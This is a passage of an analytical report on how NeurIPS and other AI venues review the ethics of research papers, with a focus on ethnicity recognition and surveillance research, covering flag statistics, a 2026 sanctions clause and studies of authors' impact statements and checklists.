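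The rule on withdrawn datasets is more precise. In the 2023 reviewer guidelines, the organisers gave the example of DukeMTMC-ReID, a person re-identification dataset that its creators had taken down. Reviewers can check a dataset's name against a list, and program chairs can search for it. But the rule applies only if the creators withdraw their data, and the creators of the main gait datasets have not.

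### Ethnicity recognition in the rules

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) mentions ethnicity recognition in a passage on papers whose application is incidental to their main contribution. The organisers suggest that authors replace a harmful application with a harmless one and still mention possible misuse, and they give "replacing ethnicity classification with bird classification" as an "extreme example". JMLR, the publisher of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, hosts guidelines for a sister journal that contain the same example.

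The advice suits a researcher who has invented a general method for classifying images and happened to test it on faces. It would not have helped the Dalian team, whose contribution was finding the parts of the face that distinguish three ethnic groups. When the application is the whole point of the research, the guidelines ask reviewers to judge whether its scientific merits outweigh the possible harm. They do not name any kind of research that always fails this test.

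The guidelines also remind reviewers that laws and ethical standards differ between countries and that some authors have no ethics board to consult. This reminder protects honest researchers at poor universities, but it also makes it harder for a reviewer to challenge an approval letter from a police institute, such as the one that approved the studies of Uyghur DNA.

Accounts of the rules' origins attribute them to wider worries about AI, not to the dispute over Uyghur faces. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal, made before the campaign, by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who wanted peer reviewers to expect papers to discuss negative as well as positive consequences. Raji told VentureBeat that the 2020 rule may have been a response to questionable papers at conferences over the previous year, such as one on software that writes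 comments and could spread misinformation.

The organisers of the NeurIPS 2020 workshop *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* linked the rules to concerns about harmful research, including research published at NeurIPS, and to AI's role in "perpetuating injustice". A December 2020 news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society described a year of scrutiny and controversy around AI.

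The campaign may have added to the pressure, since the New York Times reported on the research behind China's surveillance only two months before NeurIPS announced its rule. But none of these accounts attributes the rule to the campaign. The bird example shows only that by 2023 the people drafting the guidelines considered ethnicity classification an obvious example of a harmful application.

### Ethics reviewers in 2025 and 2026

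Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS now comment on the risks of flagged papers and recommend changes that authors could make, but the main reviewing committee remains "the sole decision-making process" for acceptance (NeurIPS, 2026). The call for volunteers asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August.

That committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, though the organisers expect to do so only in rare cases of gross violation. Under the 2026 handbook, the program chairs hold this power and may use it "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", as in 2025. The 2023 guidelines gave the decision to the area chairs. According to the call for volunteers, the organisers have previously given rejected authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Such a rejection would therefore delay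 many authors by about a year.

The 2026 handbook also covers papers that NeurIPS has already published. Anyone can report a breach of the Code to a hotline, and the organisers may investigate at any time. They can revoke a paper's publication status, inform the authors' employers and restrict the authors' future participation. The rules therefore allow NeurIPS to do what critics asked Wiley to do, even if it finds no error or missing consent form.

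Outsiders would struggle to find out how often NeurIPS rejects ethnicity recognition papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions, and authors may choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. Reviews of rejected papers become public only if the authors agree, and they have little reason to agree when the rejection was on ethical grounds.

### Rules at other conferences

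Some computer scientists had reviewed the ethics of papers before 2020. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper at the computer networking conference SIGCOMM. Its authors had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without telling them. The committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Several networking conferences also required approval from a university ethics board and reserved the right to assess the ethics themselves.

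The main AI conferences and the IEEE have since adopted different combinations of requirements. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) cover much the same topics as NeurIPS. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs leading conferences on language technology, including EMNLP. CVPR is a leading computer vision conference. The table lists their main rules in recent years.

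| Venue | What authors provide | Who decides | What can happen to a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A completed checklist | Program chairs, advised by ethics reviewers | Required changes, rejection or later removal |
| ICLR | Agreement to a code of ethics, with an optional ethics statement | Program chairs, who can consult ethics reviewers | Required changes or rejection |
| ICML | A short impact statement | Program chairs | Required changes or rejection |
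| ACL and EMNLP | A completed checklist and a section on limitations | Program chairs, advised by an ethics committee | Conditional acceptance or rejection |
| CVPR | A discussion of possible harm, which the organisers encourage | Program chairs | Required changes or rejection |
| IEEE journals and proceedings | For research on people, a statement on ethics approval and consent | Editors and the IEEE | Rejection, expression of concern or retraction |

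ICML now has the rule closest to the original NeurIPS one, but a team can comply by copying a stock sentence that the organisers supply for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the ACL conferences, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. Members of the association must also follow its code of ethics. At NAACL 2021, the association's North American conference, technical reviewers flagged papers and gave a brief reason, and the chairs of the ethics committee then removed flags that seemed mistaken. Such a filter is useful, as NeurIPS reviewers that year flagged some papers merely because they disliked them.

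The CVPR and IEEE rules matter more here than NeurIPS's, because researchers usually publish work on faces and gait at computer vision conferences and in engineering journals. None of the disputed papers on minority faces appeared at NeurIPS. CVPR encourages authors to discuss harm, which puts little pressure on a team that wants to avoid the question. The IEEE's rule is firmer but, like Springer Nature's, covers only consent and approval.

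### The sanctions clause of March 2026

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that excluded some authors because of where they worked. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation that runs the conference said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions.

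That tool covers several lists with different legal effects. Americans may not do business with people and companies on the list of Specially Designated Nationals. A separate list of Chinese companies with alleged links to the military or surveillance mainly stops Americans from investing in them. Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision, the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and the chip maker SMIC were on the investment list. An AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article wrongly placed them on the stricter one. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also named CloudWalk, another face recognition company, among the dozens of Chinese entities in the database.

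On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and to withhold services such as reviewing. Two researchers at Tencent, which is not on Caixin's list of sanctioned companies, declined senior roles at the conference. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. It also withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend, The Wire China reported.

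Some researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review for NeurIPS that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York said the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

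NeurIPS reversed course on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) took responsibility for linking to a tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed the error on a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. According to The Wire China, the conference had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. A later version of the handbook has a single line on institutional eligibility, referring readers to US State Department guidelines. The Wire China reported in April that some Chinese scientists were still turning down invitations to help with reviewing.

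The IEEE had made a similar retreat in 2019. It barred employees of Huawei and 68 affiliates from reviewing or seeing unpublished papers, then lifted the restriction just over a week later, according to Synced's *NeurIPS Paper Reviews Released, Controversies Resurface* (2020). An older precedent for keeping peer review separate from sanctions dates from 2004, when OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get US government permission before editing papers from countries under embargo, such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter.

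When a conference excludes institutions on a legal list, the government decides whom to exclude and the conference only has to check the author's employer. Under a code of ethics, the conference's own reviewers and chairs consider the data, the method and the likely use, and the author can reply or make changes. The March clause would have barred a Huawei engineer from submitting even a harmless proof about algorithms. It would not have stopped the Dalian study, because the study's authors worked at universities, and Caixin reported that no Chinese university had publicly been added to the sanctions list.

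The list did have some relevance to ethnicity recognition, however. The US Treasury put SenseTime on the investment list in December 2021 because of software that could identify Uyghurs, and added Megvii and CloudWalk days later over the surveillance of minorities. Barring their employees would have denied academic credit to companies accused of helping the police, which is close to what Moreau wanted from journals. But SMIC makes chips, and most research at a company like Huawei has nothing to do with ethnicity. A ban on all their employees would mostly punish people who had no part in the surveillance.

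Judging papers by content is fairer, but it means reviewers cannot see whether an author works for the police, which was often the clearest warning sign in forensic genetics. NeurIPS hides authors' identities from reviewers, and generally from ethics reviewers too. Authors also do not have to disclose funding and competing interests until the final version, after acceptance. NeurIPS could ask them to declare any police or military involvement on the checklist, which would inform ethics reviewers without revealing anyone's name.

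## What the conferences' own figures show

A conference's power to reject a paper on ethical grounds has little effect unless a reviewer flags the paper and the chairs act. NeurIPS has published the number of flagged papers for four years, but all the decisions for only two, 2020 and 2021. In those years, its chairs rejected or imposed conditions on about one submission in a thousand for ethical reasons.

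In the table, the totals for 2022 to 2024 include the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which takes papers whose main contribution is a dataset or a test. The totals for the other years cover only the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Flag rate | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | Not published | Not published | Four rejections and seven conditional acceptances among 13 papers reviewed |
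| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | One rejection and eight conditional acceptances |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% | Partial, for the datasets track only |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not published | Not published | None |
| 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | None |

### Decisions in 2020 and 2021

Prunkl and colleagues explain that in 2020 a flagged paper went to the ethics advisers only if its technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers qualified. The program chairs rejected four of them and accepted seven conditionally. According to the chairs' account, quoted by Computational Complexity (2021), some of the seven needed a thorough revision of the impact section, and others needed changes such as the removal of a problematic dataset. The chairs did not explain what happened to the other two papers or how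 many flagged papers had failed on technical grounds.

One of the 2020 cases concerned person re-identification. The ethics panel advised against using DukeMTMC, the withdrawn dataset of people recorded on the Duke University campus, well before the Code of Ethics covered such datasets. Following this advice respects the people recorded but does little to limit the technology, because a team can test the same software on another collection of pedestrians.

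From 2021, every flagged paper went to ethics reviewers. As a result, 250 papers received at least one ethics review that year, about 19 times as many as in 2020, according to Bengio and colleagues. The chairs took action on only nine main-track papers, compared with 11 in 2020. They accepted eight conditionally, and all eight met the conditions. They rejected the ninth because its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the final-version deadline. The Datasets and Benchmarks track, new that year, joined the process late. Reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and the track rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

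In 2021, reviewers for NAACL, the language technology conference, sent 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8%, to the ethics committee, according to NAACL. That is nearly three times the NeurIPS rate, perhaps because NAACL asked its reviewers to work through a set of ethics questions before deciding whether to flag a paper. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that seven papers were conditionally accepted, and that six of these were later accepted and one rejected. Most of the conditions concerned research on human subjects, ethics board procedures and the terms of service of websites that had supplied data, so, as with journal retractions, the main issue was how researchers had obtained their data.

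NeurIPS also accepted only 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, a gap that the nine decisions do not explain. At the overall rate, about 68 of the 265 flagged papers would have been accepted, but only about 42 were, and the chairs rejected just one on ethical grounds. Weak papers probably account for much of the gap, since some reviewers flagged papers simply for presenting results badly. Reviewers who disliked a paper's purpose could also have scored it lower without mentioning ethics, and the figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

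### How much a flag depended on chance

A 2021 experiment gives an estimate of how much flagging depended on who reviewed a paper. The organisers sent 882 submissions to two independent committees to measure the consistency of peer review. One committee flagged 23 submissions and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, the second would have had a 22 in 882 (2.5%) chance of flagging each of the 23 papers flagged by the first, for an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, about five times as many. Random flagging would produce an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time, which suggests that the reviewers were responding to something in the papers.

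They did not respond reliably, though. A paper flagged by one committee had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other (3 of 23, or 3 of 22 in the opposite direction). With so few papers, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to a third. Together the committees flagged 42 different papers, so adding a second committee nearly doubled the number that would have gone to ethics reviewers.

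Reviewers on the same committee rarely agreed either. Only eight of the 9,122 submissions received a flag from more than one reviewer. The flagged papers included serious cases, borderline cases and mistakes, so reviewers might still agree on an obvious case such as a classifier for Uyghur faces. But the organisers' own searches found papers on biometrics and surveillance that no reviewer had flagged.

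### The papers that reviewers missed

The program chairs ran a late search of the 2021 submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for words related to surveillance or to generating faces or voices. Bengio and colleagues did not publish how many papers the search found, and noted that nobody could count the ones it missed.

The chairs listed biometric surveillance among the most common ethical issues in that year's submissions, mentioning face and voice recognition and the risk of their use in criminal justice. They also listed papers that uncritically emphasised harmful applications such as police profiling. A technical reviewer who works on face recognition may see nothing unusual in another paper on it, which would explain how such work escaped notice.

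*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes another keyword search, this time for terms including surveillance, facial recognition and biometric data generation. The search again found papers with clear ethical issues that technical reviewers had not flagged. The 2021 chairs had recommended making such searches systematic, so that papers on sensitive topics would go to ethics reviewers automatically.

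A search would catch most papers about face recognition, because authors have no reason to avoid the term. It would work less well for gait recognition papers, which may discuss silhouettes and walking sequences without mentioning surveillance. It could also miss an ethnicity classifier presented as a general method for telling similar images apart.

### Disagreement among ethics reviewers

The ethics reviewers also disagreed often, but less than the technical reviewers did. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews each. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues published, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 79 papers, neither saw one in about 71, and they disagreed about the other 52. They therefore agreed on 74% of papers, compared with about 50% if they had given the same mix of answers at random.

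The reviewers also judged whether the authors had acknowledged the issue, but their answers are harder to interpret. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer said they had not. For about 35%, both reviewers had found no issue. The two groups add up to more than 100%, so in at least 17% of the papers a reviewer reported a failure to acknowledge an issue that neither reviewer had found. Perhaps some reviewers meant only that the paper did not discuss ethics.

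Disagreement may have come partly from how the organisers recruited reviewers. Of the 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, for which technical reviewers had flagged 34 papers. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, which included consent, although technical reviewers had flagged 51 papers there. Thirteen reviewers covered legal compliance for 28 papers. The ethics reviewers were therefore better equipped to spot a face recognition system that worked badly for a minority than to judge whether the people in the photographs had consented.

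Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31%, although some made significant improvements because of the comments. Ethics reviewers had little time, and the references on the paper checklist were often too brief, so they had to read the whole paper to judge whether its authors had thought about harm.

### Two counts for 2022

The organisers published two sets of figures for 2022. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that reviewers had flagged 419 papers in the main track and 81 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, 500 in all. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the numbers as 362 and 112, or 474 in all, and based the 4.37% rate on them. Neither post explains the difference, and the later one describes its statistics as preliminary.

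The organisers may have counted at different stages, for example before and after removing mistaken flags, but that alone cannot explain why one track's number went down and the other's went up. Removing the 103 main-track papers that had no apparent ethical issue leaves 316, which does not match the later figure. In the datasets track, 31 flagged papers had confirmed issues, and 81 plus 31 is 112. Someone may have counted those 31 papers twice, though the match could be a coincidence.

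The flag rate fell from 2022 to 2023 whichever count of flagged papers is right. The 2022 rate is 4.6% with 419 and 81 flagged papers and 4.1% with 362 and 81, compared with 3.77% in 2023.

Of the 31 datasets papers with confirmed issues, Luccioni and colleagues classed two as having minor issues and 25 as having serious ones. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the other four, whose problems were more severe, and left the final decision to the track chairs.

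### Did ethics improve in 2023?

The organisers of the 2023 review took the lower flag rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They were particularly pleased with the Datasets and Benchmarks track, whose flag rate fell from 25% to 11% while its submissions more than doubled. The lower 2022 count of 81 flagged papers still gives a considerable fall, from 18% to 11%. Authors may have documented consent and privacy better, or reviewers may have become more used to such datasets and flagged fewer of them.

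The fall in the main-track flag rate from 3.48% in 2022 to 3.20% in 2023 could be the result of a new form, which required reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. In 2022 they had left the area blank for 80 papers, by the later count. Luccioni and colleagues counted 115 blank flags and found no apparent issue in 103, so most of these flags were mistakes. Without the 80 blank flags, the rate rises from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. That comparison may overstate the rise, because some reviewers who would once have left the area blank probably just picked one.

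The 2023 post's table of concerns, which shows the percentage of flagged main-track papers in each area, also contains a mistake. Its 2023 percentages use the 362 papers flagged in 2022 as the denominator instead of the 395 flagged in 2023. The table below corrects them. One paper could have several flags, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Area of concern | 2022 papers | 2022 share | 2023 papers | 2023 share as published | 2023 share corrected |
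|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 47 | 13.0% | 122 | 33.7% | 30.9% |
| Privacy and security | 63 | 17.4% | 91 | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 35 | 9.7% | 83 | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 | 13.0% | 76 | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 56 | 15.5% | 63 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 8.3% | 61 | 16.9% | 15.4% |
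| Breach of the Code of Ethics | New in 2023 | New in 2023 | 53 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Legal compliance | 17 | 4.7% | 39 | 10.8% | 9.9% |

The correction lowers every 2023 share by a little under a tenth. The organisers wrote in their post that the rate at which reviewers flagged concerns about discrimination had nearly tripled. The corrected rate is about 2.4 times the previous one, or less than double if the 80 blank flags are left out of the 2022 total.

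### More submissions and fewer statistics

The number of flagged papers almost doubled in 2024. A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2024) reports 958 flagged papers, or 5.48% of submissions, and 377 ethics reviewers, but no outcomes or areas of concern.

Growth in the Datasets and Benchmarks track explains only a small part of this increase. If both tracks had kept their 2023 flag rates, reviewers would have flagged about 700 papers, or 4.0% of submissions. The other 250 or so flagged papers must come from a change in the submissions or in how readily reviewers flagged them. The increase also undermines the organisers' hopeful interpretation that the rate fell in 2023 because researchers were taking ethics more seriously. By that reasoning, a rate well above that of 2022 would mean researchers were taking ethics less seriously, and there is no good reason to believe either claim.

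NeurIPS's 2025 reports no longer gave the number of papers that went through ethics review. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) shows that main-track submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. It also gives an acceptance rate of 24.52% and lists 11 papers rejected because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, but it has no figures for ethics review. The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers, 70% more than the year before, but not the number of papers they reviewed.

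At the main track's 2023 flag rate, reviewers would have flagged about 690 papers in 2025. At the overall 2024 rate, they would have flagged nearly 1,200. Handling either number within a few weeks would be a lot of work for volunteers.

Growth may also have made flagging less reliable. The 2025 chairs acknowledged that recruiting at this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced reviewers and area chairs will handle papers. The 2021 experiment showed that experience does not guarantee a sound flag, but newcomers are less likely to know that a dataset's creators have withdrawn it.

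No figures for 2026 had appeared by early December. NeurIPS's call for ethics reviewers in May described the process but gave no past numbers. The October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026), posted on 8 November, covered grants, tutorials and events. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, so a fact sheet may still follow.

In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs of that year's ACL conference said that predicting the number of papers was a major issue, and asked for statistics from several conference cycles so that they could recruit enough reviewers. Publishing totals would not expose any author; NeurIPS did so for four years while keeping the flagged papers confidential.

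### Papers that never reached the conference

Ethics review statistics cover only papers submitted to the conference. They omit anyone who dropped an ethnicity recognition project because of the rules, as well as anyone who sent the finished paper to an engineering journal instead. The rules would have worked in the first case but not in the second, and NeurIPS would receive one fewer paper either way.

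There is some evidence that the process had effects outside the conference. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own ethics reviews, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Unlike a conference, an internal review can stop or change a project before anyone writes a paper. But the organisers did not say how many projects these reviews had changed, and none of the three institutions produced the disputed research on Uyghur faces.

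In 2021 authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions, or about 24 more withdrawals than the general rate would produce. During the response period they could see that a reviewer had flagged their paper, but the ethics reviews arrived later. Some may have withdrawn to avoid ethics scrutiny, but flagged papers also tended to be weaker, and authors often withdraw after poor technical reviews. In either case they could submit the same paper elsewhere.

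The categories NeurIPS published are too broad to isolate ethnicity recognition. The closest is inappropriate applications, which includes human rights concerns. Reviewers flagged 52 main-track papers in this category in 2021 (0.57% of submissions), 47 in 2022 (0.45%) and 76 in 2023 (0.62%). These rates are no evidence that the rules were driving harmful applications away from NeurIPS. Work on surveillance may still have fallen while papers on fake images or automated persuasion rose, but the organisers did not publish the subjects of the flagged papers.

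## What authors wrote and what researchers said

Conference statistics don't show what most authors thought about the harm their work might do, so researchers have read the impact statements and checklists in published papers, and surveyed and interviewed scientists. These methods cannot show how many people changed or dropped a project, partly because an abandoned project leaves no paper to read.

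### From a requirement to a choice

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The statements ranged from two words ("Not applicable") to 4,337 words, for OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

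In 185 papers (10%), the authors in effect declared that the requirement did not apply to them. Ashurst and colleagues sorted the 361 shortest statements by hand and counted everything over 60 words as a genuine attempt, so their count of opt-outs would miss any long statement that avoided the question. Authors opted out in a quarter of theory papers but in only 2% of papers on applications, the category that includes computer vision.

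To estimate how often authors discussed harm, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", leaving out negated uses. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones, and 80% of statements contained at least one negative word. They call this a crude measure. An author could describe police tracking in detail without using any synonym of "negative".

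In 2021, the new checklist made a discussion of harm optional. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched that year's 2,334 accepted papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9% (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*).

The search may have missed discussions that used different words. Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found none, but a sample that small cannot rule out that one in five contained one. The true share would then be nearly half, still far below the 90% of 2020. Some authors probably wanted the space for their results, and others may have written the 2020 statement only because they had to.

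### What papers on faces, bodies and surveillance said

Ashurst and colleagues counted 96 computer vision papers, whose statements averaged 166 words. Statements averaged 265 words in health papers and 223 in language papers, even with the GPT-3 paper excluded. The word "surveillance" occurred 79 times in the whole collection, so at most 4% of the statements contained it.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read statements from the same conference in random order and sorted their contents into themes. They stopped after 300, when further statements added little new. The table gives some of the themes they counted, and one statement could cover several.

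| Theme | Statements | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21.3% |
| Privacy, including surveillance | 58 | 19.3% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 19 | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | 18 | 6% |

The privacy figure overstates concern about surveillance because it includes authors who expected their methods to protect personal data. A few of the others explained how harm might occur. One team wrote that its techniques would make devices that run neural networks cheaper, which could worsen "heavy surveillance".

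Biggs and colleagues, who fitted three-dimensional models of human bodies to ambiguous images, argued that their method improved on existing ones and was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". That may well be true of their paper, but almost any gait recognition paper could make the same argument, since most raise accuracy by only a few percentage points. Enough small gains can turn an unreliable laboratory method into one that police would buy.

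Liu and colleagues found a 2021 paper whose authors admitted that their algorithm "could be used as a tool to identify minorities and discriminate against them", which is close to the main fear about Uyghur face research. The authors urged that nobody should be able to use it for harmful purposes, but did not say who should prevent this or how.

Such vagueness was common in the 231 statements from 2021 that Liu and colleagues analysed, a random 30% of those they had found. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five (2%) described one that the authors had already put into practice. Other authors asked practitioners to take care, left the problem to future work, or argued that it was common to their whole subfield. NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, but 84 statements (36%) discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits.

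In 33 statements (14%), authors attributed possible harm to "malicious", "adversarial" or "nefarious" users. These words describe someone making fake videos better than a police force, which does not consider itself malicious. The Dalian authors, for example, had presented public security as a promising use of face recognition. Liu and colleagues recommend that authors also consider harm by well-intentioned users. Researchers who build an ethnicity classifier could honestly rule out criminal misuse and still overlook the police, its most likely customers.

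### What ethics reviewers asked authors to change

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. The reviews of 215 rejected papers remained private, so the sample may lack some of the worst cases.

Reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews and removing it in six. In one of the six, a reviewer asked the authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Similarly, NeurIPS later suggested that authors replace ethnicity classification with bird classification.

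Another reviewer, who was assessing ethics, commented on a paper meant to make statistical predictions fairer. The paper's method could also infer who belonged to a disadvantaged group, and the reviewer wrote that recovering "membership of an individual in a disadvantaged group may itself be highly problematic". Critics of ethnicity recognition make the same objection.

In 14 reviews, the reviewer described an ethical problem as belonging to a whole field or type of technology. Some gave this as a reason not to reject the paper, while others still wanted the authors to address the problem. Accepting this reason is fair to individual authors, who did not create the field, but if every reviewer did so, no paper would be rejected for contributing to a harmful technology.

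Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and accepted at least some of the advice each time. This response rate was higher than the 31% for all ethics reviews that year, probably because most of the public reviews concerned accepted papers, whose authors had more reason to engage. In 15 replies, authors pointed to the benefits of their work. One team whose paper had raised concerns about surveillance cited conversation with people who have no voice as a benefit.

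### What NeurIPS authors thought of the rule

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) circulated an anonymous survey through mailing lists, chat groups and social media while the 2020 rule was still new, for their paper *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. Of the 50 people who responded, 37 had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year. The respondents chose to take part, and there were too few of them to represent everyone who worked on the more than 9,000 submissions.

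Most of the 37 authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was good enough.

One respondent predicted that statements would become "pro forma with time", because authors could look to earlier papers for inspiration. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Supporters of the rule valued the thinking more than the written statement, and one said it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 92% of respondents said example statements would have helped, though examples would also have made copying easier.

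### What face recognition researchers thought

In the same year, *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers who worked on face recognition, computer vision and AI. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 71% thought biometric research on vulnerable populations was or might be unethical. Roughly a quarter found it acceptable if the subjects consented. Most respondents were therefore stricter than the publishers in the Uyghur cases, which usually kept a paper if its consent documents were in order.

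The respondents were more permissive about software that infers sensitive traits such as ethnicity or sexual identity. About 15% would not allow such research, and more than 40% would require informed consent from the people whose data it uses. The two results are compatible, because volunteers who supply training data may be free to refuse even if the people police later scan are not.

Of the 480 respondents, 193 (40%) thought that researchers needed specific informed consent from the people in their face images, a stricter standard than researchers usually meet. Others were satisfied with following the terms of an image's licence. Just under half wanted an ethics board to approve face recognition research, although far fewer trusted such boards to do the job well. More than 40% thought journals should be more diligent, including by retracting papers, to prevent ethical breaches.

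Survey respondents worried most about private companies using face recognition, then government agencies, then the police. They were fairly comfortable with police using it in forensic work, but more than 40% wanted a ban on its use for live mass surveillance. Two-thirds of respondents came from Europe and North America and may have been thinking of their own police, not those in Xinjiang. People already interested in ethics may also have been more willing to answer the survey, which would make the field look more concerned than it was.

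ID Tech Wire also reported that respondents disagreed, with some criticising the field's practices and others justifying their own. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, told *Nature* that some researchers still thought worries about applications did not concern them, though she also saw a "real awakening in the science community".

Written answers from researchers in another field suggest that the first attitude has lasted. In *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), a study of eye-tracking researchers, those who described their work as basic research tended to see it as neutral. One wrote that it was "not designed to be immediately 'useful'". Applied researchers were more willing to discuss risks. Wiley's defence of the Dalian paper also appealed to neutrality.

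### Checklists and ethics sections in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent study covers EMNLP, the language technology conference, which published the checklists of its accepted 2025 papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They checked a sample of 2,911 items by hand and found three errors.

The researchers concluded that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, including surveillance. That conclusion is too harsh, because some language research has few foreseeable risks. They counted only 223 explanations for "no" answers to the risk question in the main track, so most of the other authors who reported no discussion of risk apparently chose "n/a", which required no explanation. Readers can't tell whether an author who chose "n/a" was avoiding the subject or had considered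 it carefully and found no risk.

Other results better support the charge of carelessness. Jinnath and Zhao classed explanations as inadequate if they were empty or no longer than ten words, and 45% of 2,074 explanations for "no" answers were inadequate by this standard. Length is a poor guide to quality, but 17% of the "no" answers on risk had no explanation at all. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves, for instance by denying that they had used or created any data or software and then confirming that they had documented it. The abstract gives a lower figure of 6% for all checklists.

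"Yes" answers were not always reliable either. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section on technical limitations. Authors also have a reason to prefer "yes". According to Jinnath and Zhao, an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions to language conferences found that some authors gave the same answer to every question, and that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Better papers may simply earn more "yes" answers, but authors might still worry that a "no" would hurt their chances.

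Recent papers on faces and emotions contain similar stock phrases. The NeurIPS checklist asked whether the research conformed to the Code of Ethics. The paper on *egoEMOTION* (2025), a dataset for recognising emotion and personality, answered "yes" and gave as its justification that the research did "conform, in every respect, with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics". *Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of Facial Mimicry in Emotion Processing* (2025) stated that the analysis of facial mimicry, like any technology, could "drive positive innovation when used responsibly or pose risks if misused".

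*OpenFace 3.0* (2025), which introduced a free tool for analysing faces, named biased results and surveillance as risks and presented the tool as a more ethical alternative to companies' private systems. The comparison is reasonable on transparency, because outsiders can inspect open software, but they can also download it and use it for surveillance.

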